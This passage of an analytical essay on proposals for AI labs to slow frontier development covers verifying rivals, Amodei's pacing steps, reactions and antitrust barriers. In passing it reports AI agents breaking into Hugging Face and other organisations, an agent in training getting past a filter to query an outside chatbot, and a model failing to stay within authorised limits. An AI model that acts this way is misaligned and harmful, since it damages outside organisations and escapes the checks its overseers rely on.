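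To tell whether it has a significant lead, Anthropic must judge what rivals have built but not released and what they will soon be able to build. Measuring their computing power would help, but a company with a better training method might need less of it. To apply the second commitment, Anthropic must assess how every relevant competitor trains, guards and monitors its models. It admits that in many cases it will lack enough information and will have to use its best judgment.

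The second commitment doesn't apply if even one competitor is secretive. Suppose Anthropic has four relevant competitors, all careful, and an 80 percent chance of getting strong evidence about each. If those chances are independent, it will have strong evidence about all four only 41 percent of the time. At 95 percent per competitor, this rises to 81 percent.

When the companies know too little about their rivals, the two policies have opposite effects. OpenAI must confirm that a rival is careless before it loosens its safeguards, so they stay as they are. Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence, so it is free to go ahead. Better information about rivals could therefore only weaken OpenAI's safeguards under its clause, but it could either require Anthropic to wait or release it from waiting. If Anthropic is holding back a model because it is far ahead and then learns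 that Birch has caught up, its promise to delay ends. The promise might also end if Birch convincingly but falsely claimed to have caught up.

The policies show that both companies take rivals into account, but they don't show that distrust is the reason. Anthropic mainly worries that its rivals will race, and an accurate report that they were racing would increase that worry. Verification would help only if some rivals were willing to be careful, or would become willing once they could check on Anthropic.

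### A request for tools

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt AI development, and promised to work on systems that would make such a slowdown or halt credible. The same week, OpenAI argued that no single company should decide the pace and that democratic governments must set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Under both positions, a company can continue development until someone else acts.

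The employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* followed on 28 July. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 signatures on the first day, with chief executives and chief scientists among the signatories. The policy institute IFP says the total later passed 1,300. It finds three claims in the statement: companies are close to fully automating AI research, this would be dangerous, and the ability to slow it down would help.

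The signatories asked only for the ability to slow down, and did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, strongly endorsed the request and described it as preparation for future coordination. Sceptics could reply that the chief executives who signed could have slowed their own companies that week. The signatories' answer, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes it, is that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Axios also reports that Sam Altman said the next day that he had discussed the "need" to slow down. However, if the companies were in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, they would need penalties as well as tools for checking each other.

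The US government had already shown that it could delay individual companies without any of them trusting the others. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks earlier in 2026 to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers after officials found that it had similar abilities. These measures limited who could use finished models but did not prevent either company from developing new ones.

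### Pauses without a promise from rivals

*AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis of joint slowdowns by the law firm Holland & Knight, recounts that OpenAI paused some of its training and slowed its wider development work after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) details the August pauses. Anthropic also had reason for caution, because its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, as it disclosed on 30 July. It described its pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

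| Company | What it paused in 2026 | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | The riskier reinforcement learning environments (it also halted outside cybersecurity tests) | Several weeks, announced on 31 August |
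| OpenAI | All other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | From late September, until it was confident in additional safeguards |

The September pause followed another escape. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in training got past a filter on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

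OpenAI's stated condition for resuming work concerned its own safeguards, not its rivals' actions. Neither company is known to have asked for a matching pause, and no inspector confirmed that either had stopped. This is evidence against the view that a developer will hold back only if it can check its competitors. Giving up a planned release is also a bigger sacrifice than signing a statement.

But the pauses differ from the choice Alder faced over its three months of testing. OpenAI's agents had just attacked another company, so carrying on exposed OpenAI to more break-ins, lawsuits and government action. Most companies will fix a fault that threatens them directly, whatever they think of their rivals. The harder case is a model that seems to work but would mainly endanger other people. The August pause in preparing models for release lasted two weeks, less than a sixth of the time Alder's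 engineers wanted. The pauses show that a company afraid of its own system will sometimes stop without trusting its rivals, but they don't show how long a company would wait if no incident had frightened it.

### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei argued that investing in safety was no longer sufficient and that companies had to improve their models' abilities more slowly. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what badly controlled agents could do. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he warned that within six to twelve months, more powerful agents might set up lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought that even an extra year or two before models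 reached critical levels could greatly reduce the danger if companies used it to study the models they already had.

His first step, embedded evaluators, was the only one a company could take alone. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed. As Holland & Knight describe it, a developer might have to pass specified safety checks before going further if its model showed a certain ability, such as breaking into software with a given success rate. Companies could also agree to limit the computing power they use for training, the kinds of training run they carry out, or how far they let AI improve AI.

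*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal by Alaga and Schuett, shows what rivals would have to verify. A developer whose model fails tests for dangerous abilities pauses some of its work, and the other developers are notified so that they can pause too. If Birch kept a failed test secret, the others wouldn't know to pause, and if Alder reported one, it would have to trust the others to pause with it. Outside evaluators could help with both problems if they had access to the tests and the training runs.

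Amodei seems to regard verification as useful but not sufficient. He wrote that voluntary cooperation "will go better" if evaluators can verify what companies do. But in a passage that The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes, he called regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective method, because it would also cover those unwilling to cooperate. Good inspection can help companies that would cooperate if they could trust their rivals, but Amodei evidently expects some companies to prefer racing, and those would need a regulator that can stop them.

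The third step is coordination with other governments, including authoritarian ones. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, Amodei acknowledged that it would be hard to verify their compliance. He also insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and supported restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Such restrictions could make verification less urgent for a while. If Chinese developers were two years behind, American companies could in principle take an extra year without any agreement. With a lead of only six months, the same delay would require either an agreement that both sides could check or a willingness to fall behind.

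### The replies

Altman agreed the same day that the industry needed to pace frontier development, and Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither endorsed the whole plan. Altman promised to match the first step, but Musk mentioned no specific policy. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis endorsed a variation of the proposal. None of these replies committed a company to a limit on how fast it develops AI.

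Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, was less receptive. ETV Bharat reported on 15 September that he had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and had pointed to Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns. His example supports the idea that companies can hold back individually. But his view of a slowdown also means that Altman and Amodei could not count on Meta to join them, however well they could monitor it.

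President Donald Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. He also said that whoever wins AI wins, according to Alberto's commentary on the politics of pacing, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Alberto also quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, describing Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei's support for chip restrictions gave that reading some basis, and a government that shared this view would have little reason to admit inspectors.

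After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Axios and Reuters reported that the next exchange was due by November. The channel could help one government warn the other that an AI system had escaped, so that the other did not mistake an accident for an attack, but it would not let either check what the other was building. IFP recommends using the talks to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and to prepare verification measures, which would be a first step towards what the July signatories wanted.

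In November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and described what Anthropic had done voluntarily towards them. He argued that the size of the risk depends on how developers behave, including whether they are willing, or required, to hold back a model when something looks wrong. Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei presented five elements as the minimum for an effective law.

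The essay also describes a way to spread good practices without inspectors. If a new employee chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This could work for practices that job candidates can see. Mowshowitz doubts the wider strategy of staying at the frontier to set a good example, because it also gives rivals a reason to go faster.

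### Whether companies may legally slow down together

American antitrust law could forbid the second step even if every company wanted it. In the 1978 case, the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' argument that public safety justified a restraint on competition. Holland & Knight warn that a court could see an agreement to slow AI development as competitors restricting their output, and would condemn it outright if it found that restricting output was the agreement's sole purpose.

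Holland & Knight contrast a promise to slow down together with an agreement to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second is much easier to defend, but it would not give Alder the promise it wants from Birch. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers only partial protection. The companies would also have to consider trade secrets, their duties to shareholders, state AI laws and lawsuits from private parties.

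Amodei anticipated part of this problem, writing that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. He mentioned government mediation or antitrust waivers in a footnote. Miller describes this as a request for a waiver that would let competing companies discuss joint limits on speed. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, adds that Europe has no authority that companies could ask for an equivalent, so an American waiver might not be enough for companies that sell there.

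Critics doubt that the companies should get one. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose their own way to structure safety talks. *The American Conservative* argues that Amodei's proposals would create a cartel, because large companies can afford heavy regulation that new ones cannot. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure can cause a race to the bottom, but objects to letting him set the pace while Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would benefit Anthropic.

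These objections do not show that the danger is false, and the regulation Amodei prefers would take some of the decision away from him. But the objections do mean that inspectors would have to establish both that companies had slowed down and that they were using the time for safety work, not to protect their profits. A public authority would be better placed than the companies to decide whether the benefits of the arrangement justified the harm to customers.

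### Missing tools or a reason to wait

The calls for verification may be sincere. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman followed, even though opening a company to outsiders has real drawbacks. Developers also face practical obstacles, since nobody can yet check a rival's training runs well, and a company that tried to negotiate a joint limit could end up in court. On this reading, developers are in something like the Stag Hunt and lack the means to reassure each other.

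A company could also use the same calls to put off a decision indefinitely. If it says it will slow down once the right tools exist, it can always find the next set of tools inadequate. Its promise would be more convincing if it specified the limit it would accept, which rivals would have to accept it too, and what evidence would be enough. Outsiders could then see whether the company kept its word when the evidence arrived. Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors comes closest to this, but it covers safety measures, not a common speed limit, and Anthropic decides for itself whether the evidence is strong enough.

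Better evidence about rivals may make little difference to those who do not want a slowdown. Zuckerberg did not say he would agree to one if he could inspect OpenAI, and Trump did not make his refusal depend on whether anyone could inspect China. They might change their minds if they came to see the danger differently, as OpenAI apparently did after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Until the American government changes its mind, companies that want to agree on a common speed limit will have to do so without government protection from antitrust law or a regulator to hold other companies to the limit.
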